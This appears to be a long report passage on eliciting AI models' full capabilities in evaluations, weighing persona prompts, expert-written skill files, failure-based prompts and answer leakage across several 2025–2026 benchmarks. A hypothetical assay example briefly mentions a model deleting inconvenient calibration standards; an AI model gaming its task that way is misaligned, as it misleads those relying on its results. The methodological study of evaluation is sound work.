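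UK AISI has a checklist for elicitation experiments. According to its summary, researchers should set an appropriate baseline, choose a specific type of analysis, run a pilot study and avoid data leakage. They should also fix egregious failures, give the model suitable tools and try every prompting technique that might help. They report negative results in a shared format so that colleagues don't repeat the same experiments. AISI calls elicitation "part science, part craft" and treats the more intuitive parts of the checklist as norms that will change.

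AISI also points out that malicious actors differ in how much domain expertise they have for writing prompts and judging the output. Evaluators can therefore choose experts whose skill matches that of the actor they have in mind. A test of what a novice could do with a model shouldn't include a page of guidance from two professional chemists, but a test of what a well-funded laboratory could do probably should.

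Neither list covers the experts' own work in much detail. The network's guide excludes "expert capability assessment", meaning evaluations that need domain expertise to judge whether a system can do specialised tasks at a professional level. It also excludes the interpretation of results and evaluations of agents, although the network says many of the guide's practices apply to agents. The assay test is outside the guide's scope both because the work is specialised and because an agent does it. An evaluator can learn from the guide how to split the tasks and keep records, but not how to choose the chemists or what to conclude from the failures they couldn't explain.

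### Telling the model that it is an expert

People sometimes use a persona prompt, such as "You are a senior analytical chemist", in place of expert guidance because it takes only seconds to write. The prompt contains no chemistry, but it could help if the model has already learned to weight the calibration line and by default gives answers suited to a layperson. Researchers disagree about how often persona prompts help.

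Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, found that persona prompting had almost no overall effect. They put 1,140 open-ended questions from six fields to GPT-4o mini, a small model, and had another model grade the answers from 1 to 5 on six measures. A one-line expert role raised the score for depth of expertise from 3.64 to 3.82 and lowered the score for clarity from 4.90 to 4.72. Accuracy stayed at 4.05. They also tried longer role descriptions, which software matched to each question. These scored slightly higher than no role when the user wanted advice (4.40 against 4.38) and lower when the user wanted an explanation (4.32 against 4.44).

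*How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found larger effects. It took requests from real conversations in which the user had given the model a role, and ran eight models on them with and without the role. The role raised expert depth by 18 to 20 points for four Qwen models and by about 8 for GPT-5.4, but barely changed it for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.3. The correctness of claims about the field rose by up to 9 points in seven of the models and fell by nearly 5 in Claude. All eight scored 17 to 30 points lower on following strict instructions, such as word limits and forbidden words.

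The two studies therefore disagree about whether a persona makes answers more accurate. The choice of models could explain this, since even the eight models in the larger study responded very differently from one another. The tasks also differed, and Ji and colleagues continued each conversation for several turns. In both studies a language model graded the quality of the answers, and it may have scored them higher for sounding like an expert. Earlier findings are also mixed. According to Ji and colleagues, Zheng and colleagues (2024) found small and unpredictable effects on multiple-choice accuracy, while a 2026 study called PRISM found gains on some types of task and losses on tasks that depend on recalling knowledge.

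The fall in instruction-following may matter most for a capability test, because a persona prompt could improve the model's chemistry answers and still lower its score if the grader is strict about format.

Persona prompts are still useful as a control. The evaluator in the assay example could run the held-out tasks with the repaired grader and only the single line about being a senior chemist. If the model passes 30 of 60 that way too, it probably already had most of the information the chemists wrote down and only needed a cue to apply it. If it stays at 24, the gain came from the content of the chemists' page.

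### From experts' judgments to written standards

In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) used a similar procedure on a real task. They wanted a model to judge the sources that chatbots cite when answering questions about the news. The guidance therefore went to a model that grades other models' work, but judging sources is also a task that a model can do well or badly.

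The team, most of whom work at the company Forum AI, began by interviewing senior practitioners. They found that asking for abstract principles was not enough, so they showed the experts AI answers and asked what had caught their attention, what they were comparing each answer with and what would have changed their minds. A small group then turned the interviews into draft standards, each with a rating scale and a space for the rater's reasons, and revised the drafts until outside experts could apply them consistently.

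The standards for sources are concrete. The judge classifies each source as primary, scholarly, think tank, journalistic, commercial or informal. It also flags outlets under state control, such as RT and Xinhua, but not publicly funded broadcasters with editorial independence, such as the BBC. A newcomer could easily get that distinction wrong, though one sentence is enough to explain it.

Two experts who had not helped write the standards then labelled about 230 sources for calibrating the judge and about 150 for a held-out test. A senior expert settled their disagreements. The team repeatedly revised the judge against the calibration labels, starting with the standards where it agreed least with the experts. A person inspected the record of each run before looking at the new score. The standards stayed fixed throughout, so nobody could improve the result by changing what counted as correct.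 The team's rule was to stop when agreement no longer improved or when the judge agreed with the experts about as well as they agreed with each other.

For comparison, the team asked two coding agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, to build their own judges without the standards. The expert-guided judge also used Claude Code. One of the measures was Cohen's κ, which corrects agreement for chance:

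κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If a judge and the experts agree on 90 percent of sources and would agree on 50 percent by chance, κ is 0.8. The table shows how well each judge matched the experts on the test set.

| Measure | Claude Code alone | Codex alone | Claude Code with expert standards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying bad sources (κ) | .03 | .30 | .79 |
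| Ranking sources (correlation) | .27 | .59 | .76 |
| Ranking whole answers by their sourcing (correlation) | .14 | .16 | .37 |
| Average error in an answer's score (0–100 scale) | 28.9 | 27.6 | 12.8 |

On bad sources, Claude Code's agreement rose from roughly chance to strong. The 95 percent intervals (−.09 to .14 before, .70 to .86 after) are far apart, so luck in the choice of sources can't explain the difference. Agreement improved less on whole answers, where the correlation was only .37 even with the standards.

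Goldfarb and colleagues call this comparison preliminary, and the two Claude judges differed in more than the standards. The unguided agents received a minimal task description and some unlabeled examples, and they had one round of revision. The guided judge was revised repeatedly against expert labels. Some of the gain may come from the labels and the extra rounds, which an engineer could have used without written standards.

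The score of .03 also depends on how the experts defined a bad source. Their definition covers commercial and informal sources, state-controlled outlets and sources writing outside their core competence. An unguided agent had to guess this. It might have used a sensible definition of its own, under which a company's technical documentation is a good source, and still have scored close to zero. So the score is weak evidence that Claude can't recognise poor sources. It shows that the judge Claude built did not reproduce this panel's definition without being told it, much as the model in the laboratory did not weight its calibration line.

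The paper's abstract calls encoding expert reasoning a step "that prompt engineering alone cannot replace", but a comparison with one round of revision can't establish that. A better test would give Claude the written standards without the labels, and then the labels without the standards. The team plans to measure how much the experts' input contributes by running targeted ablations, experiments that remove one ingredient at a time.

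## How much expert guidance has raised scores

The effect of guidance is easier to isolate when the guidance is in a skill file, a reusable set of written procedures that an agent can open while working. A skill file is usually a folder containing a document of instructions, sometimes with scripts, templates or reference material. The agent first sees a name and a short description, then decides whether to open the rest. An evaluator can run the same task with and without the folder and change nothing else.

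In *SkillsBench*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this with 87 tasks in eight domains, ranging from seismology to court forms. They estimate that a specialist working without AI would need at least an hour for all but six of the tasks, and more than four hours for 28 of them. They ran each task three times with the files and three times without on each of 18 combinations of model and harness, for 9,396 runs in total. Scripts graded the results, and a run normally passed only if it met every check.

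The mean pass rate rose from 33.9 percent without the files to 50.5 percent with them. These averages include partial credit for about 5 percent of runs, but counting only complete passes gives nearly the same gain (31.3 to 47.7 percent). All 18 combinations improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 points, and the table shows seven of them. The mean gain was similar in the benchmark's first version, at 16.2 points, according to *SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026).

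| Model | Harness | Without files (%) | With files (%) | Gain (points) | Normalized gain (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | OpenHands | 51.5 | 67.3 | 15.8 | 32.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | Codex | 46.8 | 66.5 | 19.7 | 37.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | OpenHands | 45.7 | 54.1 | 8.4 | 15.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini CLI | 36.0 | 60.8 | 24.8 | 38.7 |
| GLM 5.1 | OpenHands | 32.7 | 58.4 | 25.7 | 38.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | OpenHands | 26.9 | 50.1 | 23.2 | 31.8 |
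| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | OpenHands | 16.0 | 20.1 | 4.1 | 4.9 |
| Mean of all 18 | | 33.9 | 50.5 | 16.6 | 25.5 |

The last column is the share of the remaining failures that the files eliminated:

normalized gain = (pass rate with files − pass rate without) / (1 − pass rate without)

For GPT-5.5 in Codex, the normalized gain is (0.665 − 0.468) / (1 − 0.468) = 0.197 / 0.532, or 37 percent. DeepSeek V4 Pro gained more points (23.2) but had more room to improve, so its normalized gain is lower, at 32 percent. The measure helps compare models with different starting points, but it exaggerates small changes near the top of the scale. For example, a model that goes from 96 to 98 percent has a normalized gain of 50 percent.

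The files also changed which model looked better. In the same harness, Claude Opus 4.8 led GLM 5.1 by 13 points without the files and trailed it by about 4 with them. The 4-point difference could be due to chance, but the loss of the 13-point lead probably isn't.

Some of the variation comes from whether the agent read the files. GPT-5.5 in Codex opened a task's files in 99 percent of runs, while Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, which gained the least, opened them in 46 percent. Gemini 3.1 Pro opened them in 90 percent of runs in Google's harness but only 54 percent in OpenHands, where its score with files was 8 points lower. Li and colleagues conclude that finding the files is usually not the main obstacle, because many runs fail after the agent has opened them. But for models that opened the files in only about half their runs, the measured gain may well understate how much the guidance could help.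 Evaluators can avoid this problem by putting the specialist's paragraph directly in the prompt.

The files did not slow the agents down much on average, and for Opus 4.8 the mean cost of a run fell from $22.70 to $14.02. These figures exclude the time people spent writing and reviewing the files, which also counts toward the budget.

### Keeping the answers out of the files

Li and colleagues required each file to explain how to solve a class of problems, so that the gain would not reflect copied answers. Contributors drew the files from public repositories or from their earlier work in the field, and the task instructions never said which file to use. A language model agent audited the files and rejected any that contained the task's filenames, paths, constants or expected outputs, or the exact commands that solve the task. Maintainers then reviewed each submission by hand and ran it with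 and without the files. Of 400 submissions, 87 passed every stage.

These checks should catch copied answers, but not everything that makes a task easy. When Li and colleagues examined the ten tasks with the largest gains, they found files that specify the exact format or a numerical property that the grading script tests. A specialist might reasonably teach either, since real clients also have format requirements. But part of the gain may then be like the gain from repairing the grader in the assay example, which required no chemistry. Several of the files also include a working script, so the agent can sometimes run the procedure without writing it.

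Li and colleagues acknowledge that the extra text itself might account for some of the improvement, because they did not compare the files with irrelevant text of the same length. But the content matters to some extent, since files the models wrote for themselves lowered the scores.

### A few tasks account for much of the gain

The gains differ widely between domains. The normalized gains in this table come from the domain averages.

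| Domain | Tasks | Without files (%) | With files (%) | Gain (points) | Normalized gain (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural science | 14 | 42.0 | 70.8 | 28.8 | 50 |
| Media and content production | 5 | 23.3 | 47.4 | 24.1 | 31 |
| Cybersecurity | 7 | 29.5 | 48.4 | 18.9 | 27 |
| Industrial and physical systems | 14 | 23.9 | 39.6 | 15.7 | 21 |
| Finance and economics | 9 | 19.1 | 33.3 | 14.2 | 18 |
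| Office work | 14 | 40.5 | 53.0 | 12.6 | 21 |
| Software engineering | 16 | 37.6 | 49.2 | 11.6 | 19 |
| Mathematics and operations research | 8 | 45.7 | 55.4 | 9.7 | 18 |

The ranking is less reliable than it looks because a few tasks contribute most of the gain in some domains. In cybersecurity, the files raised the pass rate on an intrusion-detection task from 0 to 81.5 percent and on a dependency audit from 1.9 to 61.1 percent. The other five tasks lost nearly 2 points on average, so these two account for more than the domain's whole gain. In software engineering, the pass rate on one task about replaying a cache rose from 1.9 to 94.4 percent, and without that task the domain's gain falls from 11.6 points to about 6. Li and colleagues warn against drawing inferences from the cybersecurity and media figures, which come from very few tasks.

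The gain in natural science depends less on a few tasks. Four of its 14 tasks are among the ten with the largest gains in the benchmark, but its other ten still improved by about 15 points on average. Across the whole benchmark, the top ten tasks account for nearly half of the total gain, and the remaining 77 improved by about 10 points on average.

One file raised the pass rate on the flood-risk task from 1.9 to 68.5 percent. The agent has to use streamflow records to identify river stations at risk of flooding. Without the file, agents used simple thresholds or fitted the wrong statistical distribution. The file named the Log-Pearson Type III distribution, the US Geological Survey's standard choice, and gave the Python function calls for fitting it. In another task, about hedge fund holdings, no run passed without a file explaining how American regulators organise the filings and how to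 look them up. With that file, the pass rate was also 68.5 percent.

### Is thin training data the reason?

Li and colleagues suggest that guidance helps most in fields whose specialised procedures are rare in the training data, and least where models have already seen a lot of material and tools. This is plausible for software, but they have no measure of how much training data covers each domain. If thin data were the main reason, the domains that gain most might be expected to have the lowest scores without files, but natural science had the second-highest score without files and the largest gain. Finance had the lowest score without files, but its normalized gain was no better than that of mathematics. This is only weak evidence against the explanation, because differences in task difficulty could hide the pattern.

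A larger test seems to support the idea that guidance helps less in areas like software, where models have plenty of training data. In *SWE-Skills-Bench*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) paired each of 98 public skill files for software work with a real project. For each file, they generated ten tasks designed to exercise what it teaches, then ran every task with and without the file in four combinations of model and harness. The average share of checks passed was 76.6 percent without the files and 76.9 percent with them.

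The tiny gain may have other causes. The tasks spell out their acceptance criteria, which may already cover much of what is in the file. The files came from a public marketplace, and nobody limited the tasks to ones where guidance helped. A high starting score doesn't explain the result, though, because the normalized gain is also only about 1.5 percent.

Han and colleagues classify four files as helpful, two as harmful and 92 as having no statistically significant effect. If none of the 98 files had any effect, about five would still be labeled helpful or harmful by chance at their threshold, so the count of six is no evidence that any of them work. Some individual results are more convincing. A file about Viper, a library for loading a program's settings, raised the average score from 59.6 to 77.3 percent and helped in all four combinations. The tasks expected the agent to use Viper, and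 it did so in all 40 runs with the file, compared with 20 of the 40 runs without it.

The models had evidently already learned about Viper, since they used it half the time without being told to, and with the file they used it every time. In another case, the agent had to install a project's dependencies before it could run the tests. GPT-5.4-mini in Codex did this in only four of ten tasks without the file and in all ten with it, and its score rose by 41 points. The other three combinations already installed the dependencies in nine or ten of the tasks without the file, and it gave them no consistent benefit.

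These cases suggest that the gain from guidance depends mainly on whether the model would have taken the step anyway. It might miss a step because its training data barely covers the method, or because it has learned the method but fails to apply it. The Log-Pearson distribution may be an example of the second, since a government's standard method for estimating floods is probably in the training data. An evaluator could check by asking the model which distribution the Geological Survey uses. If it answers correctly but still fits the wrong distribution, the score without the file underestimated the model's knowledge.

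### Short files, long files and harmful ones

In SkillsBench, long instruction files raised scores less than short ones. Li and colleagues grouped the tasks by the total length of their instruction files. Scores rose by 19.0 points in the shortest quarter, 21.5 in the next quarter, and 14.5 from there up to the 95th percentile. They rose by only 0.7 points for the longest files, but that group has just five tasks. Tasks with one file gained 18.0 points, those with two or three gained 19.0, and those with four or more gained 10.1.

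The comparison is between different tasks, so the length of the guidance may not explain the result. People may write longer files for more complicated work, where any guidance would help less. It is still plausible that length itself matters, because a manual that covers everything gives the agent more to read and more chances to follow an irrelevant instruction. A cleaner test would give the model short and long versions of the same advice for the same task. The figures offer some support for the chemists' single page of guidance, but they don't prove that a second page would have hurt.

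On 13 of the 87 tasks, the average score fell when the agents had the files. Li and colleagues read transcripts from these tasks and report that in some, the file led the agent to use a heavy optimization procedure when a simpler one would have worked. In others, the file replaced a better approach that the model used by default, or required software that the agent couldn't debug. The advice was usually correct in principle, but the files didn't specify when to ignore it.

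The losses are small, however. The largest is 7.4 points, or four runs out of 54, and several others are only one or two runs. Many of these losses could easily be due to chance, so the transcripts show how files can do harm more reliably than the scores show how often they do.

Han and colleagues found a clearer case, in which a file on asyncio, Python's system for running several operations at once, lowered the average score from 83.2 to 66.2 percent. Scores fell by 16 to 19 points in all four combinations. They also traced a failure to a single line in a template. The task required four workflow files in a directory called "ci", but the skill file's template for almost exactly this kind of workflow used a different directory, and the agent followed the template. It failed 14 of the 16 checks, although it had passed all 16 without the skill file. A third of the worst losses in the study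 involved missing or misplaced files.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility*, reran the 87 SkillsBench tasks with three models in each of three harnesses. On 32 of the tasks, the same skill files helped some model-harness combinations and hurt others. Some of these reversals are probably luck, but the transcripts also showed that recommended procedures became a burden when an agent struggled to carry out or adapt them. An evaluator who finds that a file lowered the score should keep the default result, and perhaps try a simpler file, before deciding that expert advice doesn't help.

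### Why the average may not apply to other tasks

The 16.6-point gain in SkillsBench comes from tasks that Li and colleagues selected partly because the files made a difference. Reviewers rejected tasks on which scores with and without the files didn't measurably differ, and the acceptance criteria required tasks to be significantly easier with the files. This is sensible for a benchmark that compares how well agents use guidance, but it tends to make the average gain overstate how much guidance would help on ordinary work. As a hypothetical example, if reviewers had rejected 63 otherwise sound tasks on which the files had no effect, including them would lower the average gain from 16.6 points to 9.6.

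Li and colleagues also chose the files from the top quarter on a 12-point quality scale. The chosen files averaged 10.1, compared with 6.2 for the whole public collection. This selection is less of a concern when asking whether evaluations underestimate models, because an evaluator who wants a model's best performance would also look for good guidance.

Other features of the study may have led it to underestimate how much expert guidance helps. The contributors wrote the files independently of the tasks and without first reading these models' failures. A chemist who has watched a model delete inconvenient standards can warn it against doing so, but someone writing a general guide to calibration might not think to include that warning. Better files may also have been available. For the 23 tasks that came with a single file, Cheng and colleagues retrieved alternatives from public marketplaces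 and ranked them by relevance. In 23 percent of the comparisons, a lower-ranked file did better than the top one. Reranking the files by whether they supported the specific operations a task needed raised the pass rate of the first choice by 4 to 6 points.

The default setup may itself have been flawed. Li and colleagues list a context limit of 8,000 tokens, after which the oldest turns were dropped, but a typical run processed more than a million tokens in total. If this limit applied in every harness, agents repeatedly lost the record of their work, much as GPT-5.6 Sol did on the puzzle games. Files they could reopen might then have helped partly by restoring that record. Timeouts made up only 2 percent of failures without files and 3 percent with them.

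### Investment tasks on two harnesses

In *FinSkillBench*, Bek, Bok and Sun (2026) ran a similar comparison in investment management. Their tasks include choosing how much to invest in each of 30 companies, checking whether a portfolio breaks a client's rules, and extracting figures from company accounts. Scores run from 0 to 1, with partial credit. Across eight models, human-written skill files raised the mean score from 0.366 to 0.528. A ninth model, Phi-4, scored zero in every condition, so they left it out of the average.

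FinSkillBench's gain of about 16 points on a 100-point scale is close to that of SkillsBench mostly by coincidence. The agents without files in FinSkillBench also lacked the domain's tools and scripts, including the program that finds the best portfolio. Bek and colleagues acknowledge that the gain therefore reflects both advice and working code. They propose testing all four combinations of files and tools to separate their effects.

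Some of these tasks depend heavily on the code. To choose a portfolio, an optimizer needs a table of 900 numbers describing how the 30 share prices move together. In pilot runs, models set up the calculation correctly but could not copy the table into the tool at full precision, and the small errors changed the answer. Bek and colleagues added scripts that receive the numbers directly. Because the scripts fix a problem with the harness, any improvement they bring is little evidence of what the models know about finance.

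The results for individual tasks fit this explanation. The score rose from 0.247 to 0.719 on choosing a portfolio without restrictions and from 0.017 to 0.281 on stress testing, both of which require a lot of calculation. It rose by 0.099 on judging the quality of a company's reported earnings and by 0.069 on translating a client's request into settings for the optimizer, and it did not rise on extracting standard figures from company accounts (0.681 without files, 0.678 with them). These three tasks depend less on a solver, so they may be a better guide to what written advice adds, though their files could also include code.

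The effect of expert guidance also varied widely by model. GPT-4.1's score rose by 0.405, while GPT-5.4's rose by only 0.091 and Grok 4's fell by 0.027. Grok 4 often returned answers in a broken format, a problem that investment advice would not fix.

Bek and colleagues repeated the comparison in a second harness, Hermes Agent, with eight models, most of them also used in the first comparison. The average score without files was almost unchanged at 0.354, but with files it reached 0.679, so the gain doubled to 0.325. The two conditions in this run had different mixes of tasks. With the same mix for both, the gain is about 0.30 or 0.37, depending on the mix, which is still about twice the original gain.

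The most likely reason is that Hermes presented the financial tools as functions the model could call, whereas the first harness made it find and run scripts in a folder. Expert guidance raised GLM-5.1's score by 0.011 in the first harness and by 0.383 in Hermes. Anyone who had seen only the first result might have concluded that GLM-5.1 couldn't use expert guidance. Gemini 2.5 Pro's gain fell from 0.298 to 0.144, so Hermes was not better for every model.

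### A prompt based on observed failures

None of these studies follows the chemists' procedure of reading a model's failures and then writing guidance for it. OpenAI came closer with *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of professional work such as reports, spreadsheets and presentations. Experienced professionals from 44 occupations compared the models' work with a human expert's, without knowing which was which, and explained their preferences. The team then grouped these explanations by cause. Claude, Gemini and Grok lost most often because they didn't follow instructions fully, while GPT-5 lost mainly on formatting.

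Patwardhan and colleagues then wrote a prompt telling GPT-5 to check its work for errors, convert each page or slide to an image and look at it, avoid unusual characters, and keep its text short. They report that human graders preferred GPT-5's work 5 percentage points more often with this prompt. The prompt also eliminated the black squares that had appeared in more than half of its PDFs, and reduced the share of PowerPoint files with egregious formatting errors from 86 to 64 percent.

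The improvement clearly came from agents checking their own work. They inspected their pages as images in 97 percent of cases with the new prompt, up from 15 percent before. GPT-5 could already do this but seldom did, so its original score underestimated its ability. Even with the new prompt, nearly two thirds of the PowerPoint files still had serious errors.

The prompt contains no accounting, nursing or law. Experts helped find the failures, but an engineer could have written every line of the advice. The 5-point gain therefore measures the benefit of reading failures and responding to them, without any added benefit from field knowledge. The gain may also be slightly smaller on new tasks. Patwardhan and colleagues say that the prompt applies generally and isn't overfit to any particular question. Its wording supports that claim, but a gain on held-out tasks would be stronger evidence.

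## When the guidance supplies the ability instead of the model

OpenAI's prompt for GPT-5 contained no field knowledge, so the better score clearly reflects the model's own ability. The 10 points that the chemists' page added on the held-out tasks in the assay example are harder to attribute. The page explains how to calibrate, which is much of what makes the task difficult, so a sceptic could say that the gain reflects the chemists' ability rather than the model's. With a detailed enough page, any system that follows instructions would pass.

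The sceptic is right about some guidance, but not all of it. The chemists also had to learn weighted calibration from a manual or a supervisor, and nobody concludes from this that they can't run the assay. Whether the sceptic is right in a given case depends on how much of the solution the guidance contains and what the evaluator wants to claim about the model.

### Five levels of help

| Help | Example from the drug assay | What the model still has to do |
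|---|---|---|
| Format or practical advice | "Give each concentration to one decimal place" | All of the chemistry |
| General direction | "Make sure the calibration is sound before you use it" | Work out what a sound calibration is and produce one |
| Procedure for a class of tasks | "Weight the line toward the low standards and report nothing outside their range" | Apply the procedure to this batch and notice if it doesn't fit |
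| Strategy for this instance | "Someone prepared the 2.0 standard in this batch wrongly, so leave it out and refit the line" | Carry out the calculation |
| The answer | "Sample 17 contains 4.6" | Copy it |

If a model passes when given only format advice, the default score underestimated it. The same is nearly true if the model needs only a general direction, because advice that applies to almost any task in the field can't produce a correct answer on its own.

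People can reasonably disagree about guidance that explains a procedure. A pass shows that the model can do the job once someone explains the method. An employer wants to know this about a new hire, but an examiner wants to know whether the student had already learned the method. A strategy for one instance is a form of leakage, meaning guidance that contains all or part of the answer to a scored task. Someone has already looked at the data and made the diagnosis, so a pass shows only that the model can finish the work.

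The levels describe how much the guidance reveals, not how long or detailed it is. *Skill Availability and Presentation Granularity in Large-Language-Model Agents* (2026) tries to separate the two. It rewrites the 88 skill documents from its SkillsBench tasks in four ways, from abstract principles to step-by-step checklists, and draws every version from the same list of permitted content. Length, order and emphasis still vary, but a checklist made this way shouldn't contain more of the solution than the principles do.

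The level also depends on which tasks the evaluator wants to draw conclusions about. Advice to leave out the 2.0 standard is a strategy for one batch. If the evaluator only cares about batches in which that standard is wrong, the same advice is a procedure for that whole class of tasks. The evaluator therefore has to define the class before anyone writes guidance. Otherwise, the evaluator can end up reporting a hint that fits only the scored tasks as general advice.

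### Four prompts for the same forty proofs

In *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof*, Shu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested several of these levels on one model. In their benchmark, Merlin-Bench, a model has to prove a claim to a checking program, often by answering a series of challenges. In one type of task, the model receives two networks and must show that they differ in more than the labels on their points. The program secretly picks one network and scrambles its labels, and the model must identify which one it was. A model that can tell the networks apart gets all 24 challenges right, which a model that guesses would do about once in 17 million attempts.

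The model was GPT-5.6 Terra, which scores well below GPT-5.6 Sol on this benchmark. It had ten minutes for each of 40 tasks and worked from four different prompts.

| Prompt | What it adds to the basic instructions | Passes out of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Nothing | 9 |
| Engineer | Practical advice, such as saving every message and keeping time for the final submission | 14 |
| Student | A general direction for the type of problem | 9 |
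| Expert | The Student advice, plus how this instance was built and a strategy for it | 22 |

The Engineer prompt contains no mathematics, so Terra could evidently already do the mathematics in the extra tasks it passed with that prompt, and had been failing them because of bookkeeping or timekeeping. The gain probably isn't luck, since three baseline runs averaged 9.3 passes with a standard deviation of only 0.6, although Shu and colleagues report a single count for each of the other prompts. Runs with an execution error, such as a malformed message, fell only from 18 to 15, so some of the gain may come from better use of the ten minutes.

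The transcripts show that the Student prompt had an effect, though the pass counts make it seem useless. Shu and colleagues sorted the failures by whether Terra had found an adequate method. With the Student prompt, failures without one fell from 24 to 18, and failures in which Terra had roughly the right method but didn't complete the proof rose from 7 to 13. The general direction apparently helped Terra choose a method, but Terra then couldn't carry it out in time or without mistakes. None of the four prompts adds the Engineer advice to the Student advice, though that would be a natural combination.

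The Expert prompt added 13 passes, too many for chance to explain. But it also revealed the special structure that makes each task solvable in the time allowed, which Shu and colleagues normally hide from the model. The "expert" here is therefore someone who knows how the task was made. A mathematician given only the task would have to find the structure before writing the hint, and by then would have done a large part of the work. The 22 passes show that Terra can often complete a proof after someone has identified the structure, but not that Terra can identify it.

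The Expert prompts also vary in how much they reveal. In one task, the model must find a route that visits every point of a network once and returns to the start. The network is a wheel, a ring of points that all connect to a central hub. The hint is to find the hub, follow the ring, and replace one link of the ring with a detour through the hub. That is the whole solution apart from a few lines of code, although Shu and colleagues say their guidance is strategic and gives no concrete method. The hint for a harder task of the same type lists several steps, including removing a disguise from the network and solving a system of equations, and each step takes real work. Results for individual tasks would show how many of the 13 extra passes came from hints like the one about the wheel.

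Still, Terra failed 18 of the 40 tasks even with the Expert prompt, so the strategy was often not enough. Terra might solve more than 22 with the same strategy if the prompt also included the practical advice that helped in the Engineer condition. The three added prompts also limited Terra to one helper program at a time and 4 gigabytes of memory. The basic instructions don't include these limits, so the baseline may have had a slight advantage.

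The benchmark also has results for the top level of help, because Shu and colleagues accepted a task only if Sol could complete the proof in time when given the hidden structure and the reference solution. Sol's pass rate with the solution was therefore 100 percent on the accepted tasks. Without the solution, Sol passed 24 of these 40 tasks in the main test and averaged 21 over three runs. Reporting the 100 percent as Sol's capability would clearly be misleading. Comparing Terra with the Expert prompt to Sol with no help would be almost as misleading, because the two models would appear about equally good.

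### A physics problem and its warm-up

It is sometimes hard to tell which level a piece of help belongs to. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (Bubeck, Coester and colleagues, 2025), a collection of case studies led by OpenAI, includes one by Alex Lupsasca, a physicist at OpenAI and Vanderbilt University. He asked GPT-5 Pro for the symmetries of an equation that describes unchanging waves around a rotating black hole, meaning the transformations that turn any solution into another solution. Lupsasca had recently found three that weren't obvious, in work the model had no access to. After five minutes, the model wrongly answered that the equation had only trivial symmetries.

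Lupsasca then started a new session and asked for the symmetries of the same equation in the much simpler case of flat space, without the black hole. The model found them in about ten minutes. He then repeated his original question word for word in the same session. After another 18 minutes, the model gave the correct symmetries for the black hole.

The first prompt may have failed to bring out an ability the model already had. The warm-up contained no formula for the black hole, and the model solved it without help. Lupsasca argues that the final expressions are too structured to be a lucky guess, and suggests that the simpler problem primed something the model could already do. Physics students are often told to try a simpler case first, so the help looks like general guidance.

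But Lupsasca knew the answer when he chose the warm-up. Of the simpler problems he could have set, he picked one whose symmetries have the same structure as the ones he was looking for. This hinted that the black hole equation had symmetries too, which the model had got wrong. A physicist who didn't know the answer might have tried several other warm-ups, or accepted the model's answer that there were none. On this reading, the warm-up is a strategy for this instance, presented as an exercise.

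The warm-up may also have made no difference. The case study reports one attempt without it and one with it. If the model solves this problem in half of all attempts regardless of the warm-up, it would fail without the warm-up and then succeed with it a quarter of the time. Bubeck and colleagues themselves warn that results can depend on fine details of the prompts and be difficult to reproduce.

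On any of these readings, it would have been wrong to conclude from the first attempt that GPT-5 Pro can't derive these symmetries, because it later did. The case is much weaker evidence that the model would have found them for someone who didn't know they existed. To narrow this down, Lupsasca could ask the original question twenty times without a warm-up, then twenty times with the added sentence "Solve a simpler special case first". If that sentence works as well as his warm-up did, the model can choose the simpler case itself, and the expert deserves little of the credit. He could also ask a colleague who hasn't seen the answer to choose the warm-up.

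In another case from the collection, Sébastien Bubeck gave GPT-5 Pro the first version of a mathematics paper about how large the steps of a standard optimization method can be. The paper proved that a certain property holds for steps up to 1/L, where L describes the function to be optimized. The model extended this to 1.5/L, and the paper's own later version reached the best possible value, 1.75/L. According to Bubeck, internal OpenAI models that can think for hours derived 1.75/L from the question alone. Those models didn't need the paper, but this doesn't show how much GPT-5 Pro depended on it.

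### Feedback from someone who has the answers

The chemists in the assay example read failed transcripts next to the correct answers. In *Beyond Corrected Actions*, Zeng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) measured how much this kind of information contributes to feedback, though they studied feedback for training a model, not guidance in a test prompt. They had a larger model, Gemma 4 31B, critique the mistakes of small models that handle customer requests for an airline and a shop, then fine-tuned the small models on those critiques.

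The researchers varied whether the critic's prompt included detailed instructions on what counts as a mistake, and whether it included privileged information about the task, such as the correct actions, the customer's hidden circumstances and the grading criteria. The table shows the trained models' success rates, in percent, on separate test tasks.

| Critic's instructions | Privileged information | Gemma 4 E2B | Gemma 4 E4B | Nemotron 3 Nano 4B | Mean |
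|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No critiques, no training | – | 24.5 | 42.4 | 47.8 | 38.2 |
| Minimal | No | 32.9 | 43.3 | 57.2 | 44.5 |
| Detailed | No | 34.2 | 44.7 | 57.7 | 45.5 |
| Minimal | Yes | 40.1 | 50.0 | 60.7 | 50.3 |
| Detailed | Yes | 46.6 | 52.1 | 60.3 | 53.0 |

Privileged information raised the mean by about 6 points when the instructions were minimal and by 7.5 points when they were detailed. Detailed instructions raised the mean by only 1 to 3 points.

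The result suggests that some of what looks like expertise in feedback comes from knowing the right answer. The chemists may find errors that they would have missed without the answers beside them. Using the answers this way is legitimate on development tasks, and the gains in the table show that such feedback can help on new tasks. Experts may have less to offer in a field where nobody knows the correct answers yet. The result doesn't measure leakage in prompts, because the trained models never saw the privileged information, the critic was absent during the test, and training changed the models' parameters.

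### The best of ten prompts

Part of a gain may belong neither to the model nor to the expert, because an evaluator who tries many prompts can pick a lucky one, as in the earlier example with twenty prompts. The size of this effect is easy to estimate. Suppose ten experts each write a page of guidance, and none of the pages has any effect. The model's true success rate is 30 percent with all of them. The evaluator tests each page on 50 independent tasks, so the standard error of each score is:

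√(0.3 × 0.7 / 50) ≈ 0.065, or 6.5 percentage points

The highest of ten independent scores is, on average, about 1.54 standard errors above the true rate:

30 + 1.54 × 6.5 ≈ 40

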